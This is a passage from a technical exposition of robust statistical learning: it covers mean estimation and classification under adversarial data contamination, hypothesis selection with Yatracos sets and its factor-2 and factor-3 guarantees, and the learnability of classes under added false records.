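Bounded variance implies resilience. Suppose we delete a part with probability η whose mean is b away from the overall mean. The remaining part must have its mean ηb/(1−η) away on the other side to balance it. The variance is at least the spread between these two means, which comes to ηb²/(1−η). If the variance is at most 1, then b is at most √((1−η)/η), and the mean of the remainder has moved by at most

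ρ = √(η/(1−η)).

For TV contamination with η = 0.05, we apply this to deletions of 0.1 and get ρ = 1/3. The modulus is therefore at most 2/3, and the best possible error is at most 1/3. An example shows that this error bound is exact. Suppose one distribution puts 10% of its mass at −10/3, another puts 10% at +10/3, and both put the rest at 0. Each has variance 1, their means are −1/3 and +1/3, and they are 0.1 apart in TV. An adversary can turn either into their equal mixture, so any estimate is off by at least 1/3 for one of them. This error is about 2.7 times the 0.1257 for Gaussians.

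Thinner tails give smaller errors. Steinhardt and colleagues show that a bound on the k-th moment gives an error of order η^(1−1/k), which is √η for the variance and η^(3/4) for the fourth moment. For sub-Gaussian distributions, whose tails are at most as heavy as a Gaussian's, the order is η√log(1/η). Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that this is the best possible for sub-Gaussian distributions in general, even in one dimension. The Gaussian error is proportional to η because the median also uses the Gaussian's known shape near the centre, which thin tails alone don't guarantee.

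The same idea applies beyond mean estimation. Zhu and colleagues require that the best parameters for p also do well on every distribution left after deleting a small part of p, and that any parameters that do well on one of these distributions also do well on p. For linear regression with bounded fourth moments, this leads to an excess prediction loss of order η, compared with √η for an earlier method under the same assumptions.

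### What sampling adds in many dimensions

With a finite sample, the learner can't simply choose the member of the class closest to the data, because a continuous distribution is at TV distance 1 from any sample, even a clean one. Zhu and colleagues describe two ways around this. The learner can compare only a limited family of events, such as "the record lies on this side of that plane", or enlarge the class until it contains typical clean samples as well as the clean distribution.

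Suppose each donor has d measurements and the clean distribution is Gaussian with independent, unit-variance coordinates. If we measure the error in the estimated mean by ordinary Euclidean distance and η is not close to 1/2, the best possible error is of order

√(d/n) + η.

The dimension affects only the sampling term. With 100 measurements and 10,000 donors, √(d/n) is 0.1. Reducing it to 0.05, the size of the contamination term, takes about 40,000 donors.

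Simple methods do worse. Taking the median of each measurement separately can give an error of order η in every coordinate, or η√d in total, which is ten times too large when d = 100. Deleting obvious outliers and averaging the rest has the same problem. In 100 dimensions, a genuine record is typically about 10 from the mean, so an adversary can place all the false records 10 from the mean in the same direction, and their distance won't identify them as outliers.

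The 2016 algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues looks for that direction instead. If a fraction η of false records moves the mean by s in some direction, those records lie about s/η from the true mean on average, and they add about s²/η to the variance in that direction. With η = 0.05 and s = 0.5, the variance rises from 1 to about 6. The algorithm finds the direction with the largest variance by a routine matrix calculation. If that variance is suspiciously large, it removes records far out in that direction and repeats. Otherwise, the sample mean is already accurate.

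This method can't guarantee an error below order η√log(1/η), because the adversary can hide false records among the genuine ones in the tail, about √log(1/η) from the mean, where they hardly change the variance.

### The computational gap between addition and TV contamination

Diakonikolas and colleagues removed the logarithmic factor in 2017 for the case where the adversary can only add records. Their algorithm filters out records that lie far out in many perpendicular directions together, since a genuine record may well lie far out in one direction but is unlikely to do so in many. The remaining false records can distort the estimate in only a few directions, so the algorithm can search those directions in time exponential in their number.

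For an unknown mean and known covariance, the TV error is at most about η/√2, while no algorithm can guarantee less than about η/2. The gap arises because robust estimates along every direction confine the mean to a convex region of TV diameter η. On a line, the region's midpoint is within η/2 of every point in it, but in many dimensions the best centre may be up to η/√2 away from some points. The running time is polynomial in d and 1/η. If the covariance is also unknown, the error is still proportional to η, but the running time is quasi-polynomial in 1/η, slightly worse than polynomial.

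TV contamination appears to be harder. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart proved that a statistical query algorithm needs more than polynomially many queries to get an error of smaller order than η√log(1/η). Such an algorithm uses the data only through approximate averages of functions of one record, as most known robust methods do. The result is strong evidence of a gap but not a proof, because it doesn't cover every algorithm. The gap is small in practice, since √ln(1/η) is 1.7 at η = 0.05 and 2.6 at η = 0.001. With unlimited computing time, the best error is proportional to η in both models.

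### Close to one half

At η = 1/2 an adversary can make any two means look the same. Until recently, the general results for learning a Gaussian mean under constraints assumed that η stayed a fixed distance below 1/2. In October 2026, Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, determined the best possible error for every η below 1/2, up to a constant factor, against an adversary who sees the sample first. With unit variance and no constraint on the mean, the expected squared error is of the order of the larger of

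d/(n(1−2η)) and η² ln(e/(1−2η)).

The first expression is the error from n(1−2η) clean records. Roughly, each false record can cancel a genuine one by supporting a different mean, so if k records are false, only n − 2k are left to determine the mean. The second expression comes from the shape of the Gaussian and grows very slowly. The table shows the square roots of both for d = 100 and n = 10,000, without constants.

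| η | Effective sample size | Sampling error | Contamination error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 9,000 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.45 | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| 0.49 | 200 | 0.71 | 1.09 |
| 0.499 | 20 | 2.24 | 1.34 |

Even with 49.9% of the records corrupt, the contamination error is only a little over one standard deviation, but usable data becomes scarce as the corrupt fraction nears 1/2. Knowing something about the mean helps with this scarcity. If at most 5 of the mean's 100 coordinates differ from 0, the 100 in the sampling term drops to about 20, while the contamination term stays the same.

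When contamination exceeds 1/2, the learner can't identify the mean, but it can still make a useful guess. If the adversary adds a shifted copy of the genuine records, either set could be the genuine one, and a random choice between them is right half the time. Steinhardt and colleagues extend this to any genuine fraction. If 30% of the records are genuine and resilient, the learner can randomly choose an answer that is close to their mean with probability at least 0.15.

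### Classification: η or 2η

The gap between η and 2η also appears in learning a yes/no rule. Each record carries a label from an unknown rule in a known class, and an adversary corrupts a fraction η of the records. The error is the probability that the learner's classifier disagrees with the true rule on a clean record.

Suppose a bank wants to predict from a questionnaire whether a donation will be usable. Two possible rules differ only on recent travellers, who make up 10% of donors. With η = 0.05, the adversary can flip the labels of half the travellers, so that their labels are split evenly whichever rule is true. A classifier that gives every traveller the same answer is wrong on 10% of donors under one of the rules. A classifier that flips a coin for each traveller is wrong on 5% of donors under either rule. It corresponds to the improper learner that returns the mixture of two towns.

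The obvious method is empirical risk minimisation, which chooses the rule in the class with the fewest mistakes on the data. It guarantees an error of about 2η. The true rule makes at most ηn mistakes on the corrupted sample, so the chosen rule makes no more than that. But those mistakes may all be on genuine records, and the chosen rule may also be wrong on the ηn genuine records that the adversary replaced. In 2002 Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz proved that no classifier with a fixed answer for each record can guarantee a smaller error. Whether randomised classifiers could reach η remained open until *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) settled the question. The table gives the best possible errors with enough data.

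| What the adversary does | Fixed answers | Randomised answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplies each record with probability η | η/(1−η) | η/(2(1−η)) |
| Changes labels only | 2η | η |
| Replaces records; learner knows the distribution of unlabelled records | 2η | η |
| Replaces records; learner doesn't know it | 2η | 3η/2 |

Each error in the first three rows is either the largest distance that addition or TV contamination can hide, or half that distance. In the last row, the learner has to work for every distribution of questionnaires. The 3η/2 can be read as η/2 for the false records plus η for the genuine ones that disappeared, since the learner doesn't know what kinds of donor are missing. An uncorrupted set of unlabelled questionnaires is enough to reduce the error to η.

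The achievable error also depends on whether we measure it against the true rule or the corrupted labels. If the adversary changes only labels and we measure error against the corrupted labels, empirical risk minimisation already achieves about η. As with distributions, the optimal learner has to be improper. Blanc proves that random mixtures of rules from the class can't reach the optimal errors, so the optimal classifiers mix majority votes among several rules. If no single record is common, randomly rounding the classifier's probabilities to 0 or 1 gives a deterministic classifier with nearly the same error.

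When the learner knows the distribution of unlabelled records, the method resembles minimum distance estimation. For every rule in the class, it estimates what fraction of the data an adversary must have changed if that rule is the true one. It then looks for a randomised classifier whose disagreement with each rule is at most that rule's fraction plus ε. The adversary changed a fraction η of the data, so the classifier's error against the true rule is at most about η + ε. The hard part of the proof is showing that one classifier can satisfy all these conditions at once.

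Blanc's search for that classifier was not efficient. Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*, replaced it with a procedure that improves the classifier over many rounds. It runs in polynomial time if it can call a routine for empirical risk minimisation. Empirical risk minimisation is intractable in the worst case even for linear classifiers, so they also give algorithms that don't need it. For a linear classifier on d-dimensional Gaussian records, the running time is d raised to a power of about 1/ε². This is polynomial in d for a fixed ε but far too slow in practice when ε is small, because the exponent is already of order 100 at ε = 0.1.

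## Choosing among candidate distributions from finitely many samples

A learner can't find the candidate closest to the sampled distribution r by measuring each candidate's total variation distance to the data, because a continuous distribution is at distance 1 from the empirical distribution of any finite sample.

Large finite domains cause the same problem. A fair lottery over k tickets is at TV distance 1/2 from a rigged one in which a random half of the tickets can't win. But draws from the two have the same distribution until some ticket wins twice, which takes on the order of √k draws. Aamand, Aliakbarpour and colleagues (2025) point out in *How fast can you find a good hypothesis?* that measuring the distance from r to even one known distribution takes a sample that grows almost in proportion to k.

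Let r be the sampled distribution, which can be anything, let h₁, …, h_N be the candidates, and let OPT be the smallest of the distances TV(r, h_i). If r is a contaminated version of one of the candidates, OPT is at most η. In 1985 Yatracos showed that a learner can choose a good candidate without measuring its distance from r.

### Comparing two candidates

The learner compares h₁ and h₂ on their Yatracos set S, the set of outcomes to which h₁ gives more probability than h₂. The gap h₁(S) − h₂(S) equals TV(h₁, h₂). As in the crude test for two known distributions, the learner chooses the candidate whose probability for S is closer to the fraction of the sample in S.

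Here is an example with three blood groups.

| Group | h₁ | h₂ | r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Other | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

S contains only group O. With enough donors, the sample frequency of O is close to 0.45, which is 0.05 away from the probability h₁ gives O and 0.25 away from the probability h₂ gives it, so the test picks h₁. This is the right choice, because the true distance from r is 0.10 for h₁ and 0.25 for h₂. The test understates the distance to h₁ because it uses only the frequency of group O, which leaves out the error in how h₁ splits the remaining donors.

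An event can understate a distance but never overstate it, and sometimes this makes the test choose the worse candidate:

| Outcome | h₁ | h₂ | r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Now S contains outcomes 1 and 2, with probability 0.51 under h₁, 0.40 under h₂ and 0.45 under r. The test chooses h₂ because 0.45 is closer to 0.40 than to 0.51, although h₂ is 0.15 from r and h₁ only 0.06. An adversary started from h₁ and moved 0.06 of mass from outcome 2 to outcome 3, two outcomes on which the candidates hardly differ. That removes mass from S without bringing r closer to h₂. If the candidates differ even less on outcomes 2 and 3, h₂ can win while being almost three times as far from r as h₁ is.

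### The proof of factor 3

Minimum distance selection chooses among N candidates using the Yatracos set of every pair. The score of a candidate h is the largest gap |h(B) − r̂(B)| over all these sets B, where r̂(B) is the fraction of the sample in B. The learner outputs the candidate ĥ with the smallest score.

Let h* be a candidate closest to r, so TV(r, h*) = OPT, and suppose r̂(B) is within γ of r(B) for every Yatracos set B. Let S be the Yatracos set of h* and ĥ.

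1. TV(r, ĥ) ≤ TV(r, h*) + TV(h*, ĥ). This is the triangle inequality for distributions.
2. TV(h*, ĥ) = |h*(S) − ĥ(S)|, because S separates these two candidates exactly.
3. |h*(S) − ĥ(S)| ≤ |h*(S) − r̂(S)| + |r̂(S) − ĥ(S)|. This is the triangle inequality for numbers.
4. The right side of step 3 is at most the score of h* plus the score of ĥ, and so at most twice the score of h*, because ĥ has the smallest score.
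5. For every Yatracos set B, |h*(B) − r̂(B)| ≤ |h*(B) − r(B)| + |r(B) − r̂(B)| ≤ OPT + γ. This is the triangle inequality for numbers again, and it shows that the score of h* is at most OPT + γ.

Together these give

TV(r, ĥ) ≤ OPT + 2(OPT + γ) = 3·OPT + 2γ.

The bound on the error against the clean distribution p is smaller if p is on the list. Steps 2 to 5 hold for any candidate in place of h*, and using p gives TV(p, ĥ) ≤ 2η + 2γ.

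### How many samples this takes

By Hoeffding's inequality, the sample frequency of a fixed event misses its true probability by more than γ with probability at most 2·exp(−2nγ²). There are fewer than N²/2 pairs of candidates, so the probability that any of the Yatracos sets misses by more than γ is at most N²·exp(−2nγ²). Setting γ = ε/2, this is at most δ when

n ≥ (2/ε²)·ln(N²/δ),

which is of order log(N/δ)/ε². The number of possible outcomes doesn't appear. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, a list of 100 candidates needs about 11,000 samples and a list of a million needs about 26,000.

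No method can do better than this by more than a constant factor, even if r is on the list. *Statistically Optimal and Near Linear Time Hypothesis Selection* (Kale, Shaeiri and Talwar, 2026) sketches the reason. Suppose each draw picks a coin at random from a set, tosses it, and reports which coin it was and how it landed. Each coin lands heads with probability ½ + 6ε or ½ − 6ε, and each candidate is a different assignment of these biases. With on the order of log N coins, we can choose N assignments such that any two disagree on at least a quarter of the coins. The candidates are then at least 3ε apart, so a learner with error ε has identified the right one. That takes about log N bits of information, and each toss supplies only on the order of ε² bits. The log(1/δ) part comes from the problem of telling a single coin with heads probability ½ + 2ε from one with ½ − 2ε.

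### Infinite classes

An infinite class can have infinitely many Yatracos sets, so we can't add up their failure probabilities. We instead use the VC dimension to measure how complicated the family of Yatracos sets is. A family of events shatters a set of points if, for every subset of the points, some event in the family contains that subset and none of the other points. The family's VC dimension, V, is the size of the largest set it shatters.

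If V is finite, on the order of (V + log(1/δ))/ε² samples are enough for the frequencies of all events in the family to be simultaneously within ε/2 of their true probabilities. The same five steps then apply, except that the learner may have to accept a score very close to the smallest one.

The density curves of two different Gaussians on a line with variance 1 cross once, so every Yatracos set is a half-line. Half-lines shatter two points but not three, since no half-line contains only the middle point, so V = 2. If the variances can differ, two curves can cross twice. The sets are then intervals, half-lines and the complements of intervals, and V = 3. In d dimensions, V is d + 1 when all the Gaussians have the same covariance and at most (d+1)(d+2)/2 otherwise. With 100 measurements per donor, V is 101 in the first case and at most 5,151 in the second.

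A finite V is sufficient for learning, but it isn't necessary when the samples are clean. Suppose each candidate distribution puts probability 1/2 on a point that lists the rest of its support, and spreads the other 1/2 evenly over the listed points. A few draws will probably include the first point, which reveals the whole distribution. Yet the Yatracos sets for the class of all such distributions shatter sets of every finite size, so V is infinite.

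### A lottery that defeats proper learners

A proper learner can't improve on factor 3 unless its sample size grows with the size of the domain. Aamand and colleagues prove this with a construction that works like a lottery. The tickets come in four colours, with k rolls of each colour and 101 tickets in each roll. The table gives each ticket's probability as a multiple of the average.

| Colour | h₁ | h₂ | r, if h₁ is the nearest candidate |
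| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 1.01 | 1 | 1.01, but 0 for one secret ticket per roll |
| Blue | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99, but 2 for one secret ticket per roll |
| Green | 1 | 1.01 | 1 |
| Yellow | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |

If h₂ is the nearest candidate, green and yellow have the secret tickets instead, and red and blue are average. An adversary flips a fair coin to pick the nearest candidate and chooses the secret tickets at random.

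The secret ticket brings every roll's total to 101, with 100 tickets at 1.01 and one at 0 in a red roll, and 100 at 0.99 and one at 2 in a blue roll. So every roll is as likely to win as in a fair lottery. The learner doesn't know which ticket in a roll is secret, so a single winning ticket from it is equally likely to be any of the 101. The draws therefore look exactly like those of a fair lottery until two winning tickets come from the same roll. With n draws, the probability of that is at most n²/(8k), which is about 1% for 1,000 draws and 10 million rolls of each colour.

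The sample therefore gives almost no information about which candidate is nearest, and a proper learner picks the wrong one about half the time. If h₁ is nearest, it differs from r only on the secret tickets, and its distance from r is 1.01k/(404k) = 0.0025. The other candidate is also off by 1% on the rest of the red and blue tickets and on all the green and yellow ones. Its distance is 3.01k/(404k) = 0.00745, or 2.98 times as large. The ratio approaches 3 as the rolls get longer. With N candidates and 2N colours, a proper learner finds the nearest candidate about one time in N.

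Bousquet and colleagues had published a proof of this limit in 2019, but it had a gap. They scattered the secret tickets at random over a whole colour instead of putting one in each roll, and argued that a sample with no repeated ticket looks like one from a fair lottery. This holds for a single draw but not for two or more, because repeats are slightly more common among the colours with secret tickets, so ruling out repeats makes pairs of those colours slightly rarer. Aamand and colleagues found the error and repaired the proof by adding the rolls, and Bousquet and colleagues have since corrected their paper.

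### No learner beats 2

An improper learner can do better here by answering that the lottery is fair. This answer is wrong by 1 on each secret ticket and by 0.01 on each of the other 100 tickets in the same roll, so its distance from r is 2k/(404k), or 1.98 times OPT.

No other answer does better on average. Suppose the learner assigns a value to one red ticket. If h₁ is nearest, the true value is 0 with probability 1/101 and 1.01 otherwise. If h₂ is nearest, it is 1. A guess of 1 has an average error of 2/101 in the first case and 0 in the second, averaging 1/101 over the two cases. A guess of 1.01 has an average error of 0.01 in both cases, which is slightly more than 1/101, and any guess outside this range is worse. The other colours work the same way. Summing 1/101 over all 404k tickets and halving gives 2k again.

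The learner could improve its guesses for the rolls it has drawn from, but those are a negligible part of the lottery when k is large. OPT stays at 0.0025 however large k is, so a small ε doesn't help the learner either. Chan, Diakonikolas, Servedio and Sun proved the limit of 2 in 2014 with a similar construction.

Both limits apply only to learners whose sample size doesn't depend on the domain. With on the order of k/ε² samples from a domain of k outcomes, the sample frequencies are within ε of r, so a learner that outputs them achieves factor 1.

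### How an improper learner reaches 2

Bousquet and colleagues start from a short observation. Suppose the learner finds a distribution s that is no farther from each candidate than r is, up to ε:

TV(s, h_i) ≤ TV(r, h_i) + ε for every i.

Then one use of the triangle inequality gives TV(s, r) ≤ TV(s, h*) + TV(h*, r) ≤ 2·OPT + ε. Such an s always exists, because r satisfies all the conditions. If the clean distribution p is on the list, the condition for p gives TV(s, p) ≤ η + ε, where η is unavoidable and ε is the sampling error.

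The obvious difficulty is that the learner can't measure TV(r, h_i). It doesn't have to. Let B_i be the set of outcomes to which h_i gives more probability than s. Then TV(s, h_i) is exactly h_i(B_i) − s(B_i), while TV(r, h_i) is at least h_i(B_i) − r(B_i). Subtracting,

TV(s, h_i) − TV(r, h_i) ≤ r(B_i) − s(B_i).

The unknown distance no longer appears, and the right side involves only the probability of one event. If the probability of each B_i under r exceeds its probability under s by at most ε, then s satisfies every condition.

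For two candidates, Mahalanabis and Štefankovič obtained factor 2 in 2008 by using a mixture. The weights are chosen so that the mixture gives the Yatracos set the same probability as r does. If no mixture can, the nearer candidate is used. In the blood-group example, mixing five parts h₁ with one part h₂ gives (0.45, 0.30, 0.25), which is 0.05 from r, half the error of h₁. In the example where the test chose the wrong candidate, the mixture gives h₁ a weight of 5/11 and is 0.109 from r, compared with 0.15 for the test's choice.

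Mixtures lose most of their advantage as the list of candidates grows. Aamand and colleagues proved that the best factor for a mixture of N candidates is 3 − 2/N, which is 2 for two candidates but 2.8 for ten. Mixtures fall short in the lottery because the best answer is the fair lottery, and every mixture of the candidates favours some colours over others.

Medians don't have this problem. With three candidates and six colours, a red ticket gets the values 1.01, 1 and 1, whose median is 1. Taking the median for each ticket gives the fair lottery exactly. The fast algorithms of 2026 use weighted versions of this idea.

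### Faster algorithms for factor 3

The constant matters because people often use these methods on grids. To learn a class with 20 parameters, one can use the points of a fine grid over the parameters as candidates, so that OPT is at most the error due to the grid spacing. For the same final error, a method with factor 9 needs a grid three times finer than a method with factor 3, which multiplies the number of candidates by 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. The sample size grows only with the logarithm of N, but the running time grows at least in proportion to N.

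Yatracos's method checks every candidate on every Yatracos set, so its running time grows like N³. The proof uses only the set that separates ĥ from h*, so it's enough to check each candidate on the N − 1 sets that involve it. Mahalanabis and Štefankovič used this to reduce the running time to order N².

Getting the running time below N² while keeping factor 3 was hard partly because the learner can't check its own answer. If a fast algorithm succeeds two times out of three, one can normally run it repeatedly and keep the best result. But choosing the best result is itself a selection problem, and solving it with factor 3 raises the overall factor to 9.

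*Optimal Hypothesis Selection in (Almost) Linear Time* (Aliakbarpour et al., 2024) achieved a factor of 3 in time almost proportional to N, but with a steep dependence on the failure probability δ. Aamand et al. reduced that dependence to 1/δ and asked whether log(1/δ) was possible. *Hypothesis Selection via Weighted Medians* (Zou, October 2026) showed that it is. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

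| Year | Running time | Steps for N = 1,000,000, ε = 0.05, δ = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1985 | N³/ε² | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| 2008 | N²/ε² | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 2024 | N/(δ³ε³) | 8 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2025 | N/(δε²) | 4 × 10¹¹ |
| 2026 | N/ε² | 4 × 10⁸ |

The 2024 bound is worse than the 2008 bound at this δ, even though it depends linearly on N. The 2024 bound is much better if a failure rate of one in ten is acceptable.

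Zou's algorithm gives every candidate a weight and updates the weights in rounds. For any outcome x, let u(x) be the weighted median of the candidates' probabilities for x. In each round the algorithm takes one draw from r and one from an easily sampled stand-in for u, and uses them to estimate which candidates tend to lie on the same side of the median as r. It raises the weights of those candidates, which pulls the median towards r. After on the order of log(N/δ)/ε² rounds, the median functions are, on average, at most order ε farther from any candidate than r is. By the argument for factor 2, they are within about 2·OPT of r on average.

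The algorithm can measure each candidate's distance to the median functions because they come from known candidates, whereas r is unknown. It outputs the candidate with the smallest average distance, which is at most about OPT because h* is within about OPT of the median functions on average. Adding the average distance from the median functions to r bounds the output's error by about 3·OPT. Each round uses the candidates' probabilities at only two outcomes, so it takes time proportional to N.

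### Factor 2 without dependence on the domain

The first algorithms to achieve factor 2 needed far more data than Yatracos's method. The algorithm of Bousquet and colleagues keeps a lower bound on each distance TV(r, h_i), starting from 0. If some distribution lies within ε of meeting all the bounds, the algorithm outputs it. Otherwise, a theorem from game theory gives functions whose averages under r reveal a bound that is too low, and the algorithm raises that bound. It does this at most on the order of N/ε times. For infinite domains, the sample size grows like √N or N rather than log N.

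Kale and colleagues recount that by 2021 the required sample size had fallen to the order of log N/ε² for a fixed δ, up to logarithmic factors. But the running time still grew with the number of possible outcomes, so the algorithm never finished for continuous quantities.

Their own algorithm, published in November 2026, removes both defects. It takes on the order of log(N/δ)/ε² samples, the same as Yatracos's method. Up to logarithmic factors, its expected running time is of order N/ε² + 1/ε⁴, regardless of the domain. Once N exceeds 1/ε² (400 for ε = 0.05), achieving factor 2 takes about as much time as achieving factor 3.

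The algorithm puts a weight on each candidate's condition and one more on the condition that the total probability is at most 1. In every round it forms the function that best satisfies the weighted conditions. At each outcome, this function is a weighted quantile of the candidates' probabilities. With at most one draw from r, the algorithm estimates which candidates' sets B_i are likelier under r than under this function, up to a scale factor, and shifts weight towards those candidates' conditions. A weighted average of the functions over all rounds, rescaled to add up to 1, satisfies every condition up to order ε. The algorithm only needs to know which of two candidates gives an outcome higher probability, not the probabilities themselves.

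Kale and colleagues report that Aamand and five co-authors independently reached the same guarantee, also with weighted quantiles, in the preprint *A good way to find good hypotheses*. Their algorithm evaluates the candidates' probabilities rather than just comparing them, and the time for each draw from its output grows with N. One version of the algorithm by Kale and colleagues takes time per draw that doesn't depend on N.

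The constants in these proofs are still a serious obstacle in practice. With a million candidates, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, the formula for Yatracos's method gives about 28,000 samples, while the proofs for the new algorithms require about 3.5 million (Zou) and 31 million (Kale and colleagues). These last two figures were not optimised, and the algorithms may work with far fewer samples. The factor-2 output is also awkward to use, because its description contains about one number per candidate per round, or tens of trillions of numbers at this size, whereas a proper learner returns one entry from the list.

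All of these fast algorithms need a finite list of candidates. For infinite classes whose Yatracos sets have finite VC dimension, minimum distance selection gives factor 3. Bousquet and colleagues asked in 2019 whether factor 2 is possible for every such class.

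## Why every learnable class tolerates added mass

Some learnable classes have neither a finite list of candidates nor Yatracos sets of finite VC dimension, so minimum distance selection can't learn them on its own. One is the class mentioned earlier, whose members each put probability 1/2 on a point that lists the rest of their support. Different members have different such points, so they are at least 1/2 apart in TV, and no finite list comes close to all of them.

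Now suppose a forger adds tickets to the drum, including false master tickets. A learner that trusts the first master ticket it draws can go badly wrong. Ben-David and colleagues proved that a safer learner exists for this class and for every other learnable class. If the samples come from r = (1−η)p + ηq, where p is in the class and q is arbitrary, then with probability at least 1−δ the learner's output is within

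- 2η + ε of the clean distribution p, and
- 3η + ε of the sampled distribution r.

The second bound follows from the first because p and r are at most η apart. The learner isn't given η, and the number of samples depends only on the class, ε and δ.

### Classes with a finite list

Many familiar classes have a finite cover, a list of distributions such that every member of the class is within some small distance of an entry. Selection rules work whatever distribution the samples come from, so for these classes additive contamination needs no new method. In *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, Chen, Gao and Ren (2015) run a tournament on the cover. They compare each pair of candidates on its Yatracos set and take the candidate with the most wins as the estimate. If the clean distribution is one of two candidates at distance t > 2η, the probabilities of the two possible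 mistakes sum to at most 4·exp(−n(t−2η)²/2).

For densities on an interval that are smooth to about the first derivative, the resulting error is on the order of n^(−1/3) or η, whichever is larger. No estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With 10,000 records, n^(−1/3) is about 0.046, so up to roughly 460 false records leave the order of the error unchanged. Jung and Gao treat Gaussian mixtures similarly, using Yatracos's original rule.

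The lottery class has no finite cover, so the list of candidates has to come from the data.

### The subset algorithm

Ben-David and colleagues build the list by brute force:

1. Split the sample at random into two parts.
2. Run the clean-data learner on every subset of the first part, and keep all the outputs as candidates.
3. Choose among the candidates with Yatracos's rule, using the frequencies in the second part.

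Step 2 works because added records leave the genuine ones intact. Each record is genuine with probability 1−η, and the genuine records in the first part are independent draws from p. The learner doesn't know which records are genuine, but one of the subsets consists of exactly those records, so the learner's output on that subset, h*, is close to p. The other candidates can be anything, including distributions the forger designed.

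In the lottery, this means listing every master ticket in the first part. If η = 0.05, the true master ticket makes up about 47.5% of the records, while a false one makes up at most about 5%. Each candidate lottery gives its own master ticket probability 1/2. In the second part, that probability therefore differs from the observed frequency by a few percentage points for the true candidate and by at least about 45 for every false one.

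Step 2 fails when mass is removed instead of added. The remaining records are all genuine, but they follow what is left of p, so there may be no subset of them that looks like a sample from p.

Step 3 needs fresh records because the candidates depend on the first part of the sample. It also requires the forger to be oblivious. A forger who sees the whole sample first can plant records that depend on the others, so the second part no longer gives an independent check. Lechner and colleagues proved that the theorem fails in that case.

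The same approach gives a stronger result for binary classifiers. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021) runs a clean-data learner on every labelling of an unlabelled sample that the class allows, then uses fresh labelled data to choose among the resulting classifiers. One of those labellings comes from the best classifier in the class, however the adversary changed the labels. This is why every learnable class is also robustly learnable in standard classification, but not in distribution learning.

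### Where the budget goes

Write ĥ for the algorithm's output, S for the Yatracos set of h* and ĥ, and r̂(B) for the frequency of a set B in the second part. The proof follows the steps for factor 3 but measures every error against p:

TV(ĥ, p) ≤ TV(h*, p) + |h*(S) − p(S)| + |p(S) − r̂(S)| + (the score of ĥ).

The score of ĥ is at most that of h*, which is at most the maximum of |h*(B) − p(B)| + |p(B) − r̂(B)| over all Yatracos sets B.

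The proof compares h* with p three times and p with the observed frequencies twice. Contamination affects only the comparisons with the observed frequencies, where it shifts the frequency of any set by at most η.

| Cost | How often | Each time | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contamination shifts a frequency | 2 | η | 2η |
| h* isn't exactly p | 3 | ε/9 | 3ε/9 |
| Sampling error among genuine records | 2 | ε/9 | 2ε/9 |
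| More false records than expected | 2 | 2ε/9 | 4ε/9 |

The total error is 2η + ε. Five things can go wrong, each with probability at most δ/5: there are too few genuine records overall, too few in the first part, or too few in the second; the clean-data learner fails; or the frequencies in the second part are unrepresentative.

Contamination can raise the true distribution's distance from the data by η and lower a rival's by η at the same time. Suppose every donor in the true town is group O, but test entries marked AB make up 5% of the records, so η = 0.05. In a second candidate town, 10% of donors are AB. The records are at distance 0.05 from both towns, so Yatracos's rule may choose either. Without the test entries, the distances would have been 0 for the true town and 0.10 for the second. If the rule chooses the second town, the error is 0.10, which is 2η.

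### What it costs

Let m be the number of clean draws that the original learner needs for accuracy ε/9 and failure probability δ/5. The proof takes

n₁ = the larger of 2m and 162(1 + ln(5/δ))/ε²

records for the first part and

n₂ = 162(2n₁ + ln(5/δ))/ε²

for the second. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, n₁ is at least about 90,800, however easy the class is. The number of subsets is then 2 to the power 90,800, which has more than 27,000 digits. The second part needs about 2.9 billion records. Tightening ε to 0.01 raises that to 29 trillion, since n₂ grows at least like 1/ε⁴.

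Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that this algorithm cannot be run in practice, and they think an efficient one is probably too much to hope for at this level of generality. The theorem shows only that some finite sample is enough. The sample needed for selection grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, and the list of candidates is exponentially long in n₁, so n₂ is only proportional to n₁.

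Much of the required sample size comes from covering every class with one argument. In the lottery, one genuine master ticket is enough. If η is below 1/2, more than a quarter of the records are genuine master tickets, so a first part of 17 records contains at least one with probability above 99%. Those records give at most 17 candidates, and by the formula for Yatracos's rule, the second part then needs about 1,800 records.

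Other classes have a sample compression scheme, in which a decoder can approximately reconstruct the distribution from a short message made of a few well-chosen records and a few extra bits. For such a class, the algorithm can try every possible message. If a message consists of 10 records out of 1,000, there are 10³⁰ ordered choices, and about 28,000 fresh records are enough to compare all the resulting distributions at ε = 0.1, though trying them all would take far too much computation. *Robust Learnability of Sample-Compressible Distributions under Noisy or Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) shows that compressible classes also remain learnable in TV when an adversary perturbs the samples, which the subset theorem doesn't cover.

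### Are 2 and 3 the right factors?

Ben-David and colleagues expected a factor of about 2, by analogy with selection from a finite list, but knew of no lower bound for the additive case. The best achievable factor depends on whether the learner is proper.

Added records can make two distributions at distance η/(1−η) indistinguishable, so a proper learner cannot guarantee a smaller error. Diakonikolas and colleagues conclude that this limit holds for every algorithm, but an improper learner can halve the error by returning a mixture of the two. At η = 0.05, the lower bounds are 0.053 for proper learners and 0.026 for improper ones, compared with the theorem's 0.10.

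As η approaches 1/2, the lower bound η/(1−η) and 2η both approach 1, so no proper learner can have a single factor below 2 that holds for every η. For small η, the lower bound is only about half of 2η, and a different score in step 3 closes the gap.

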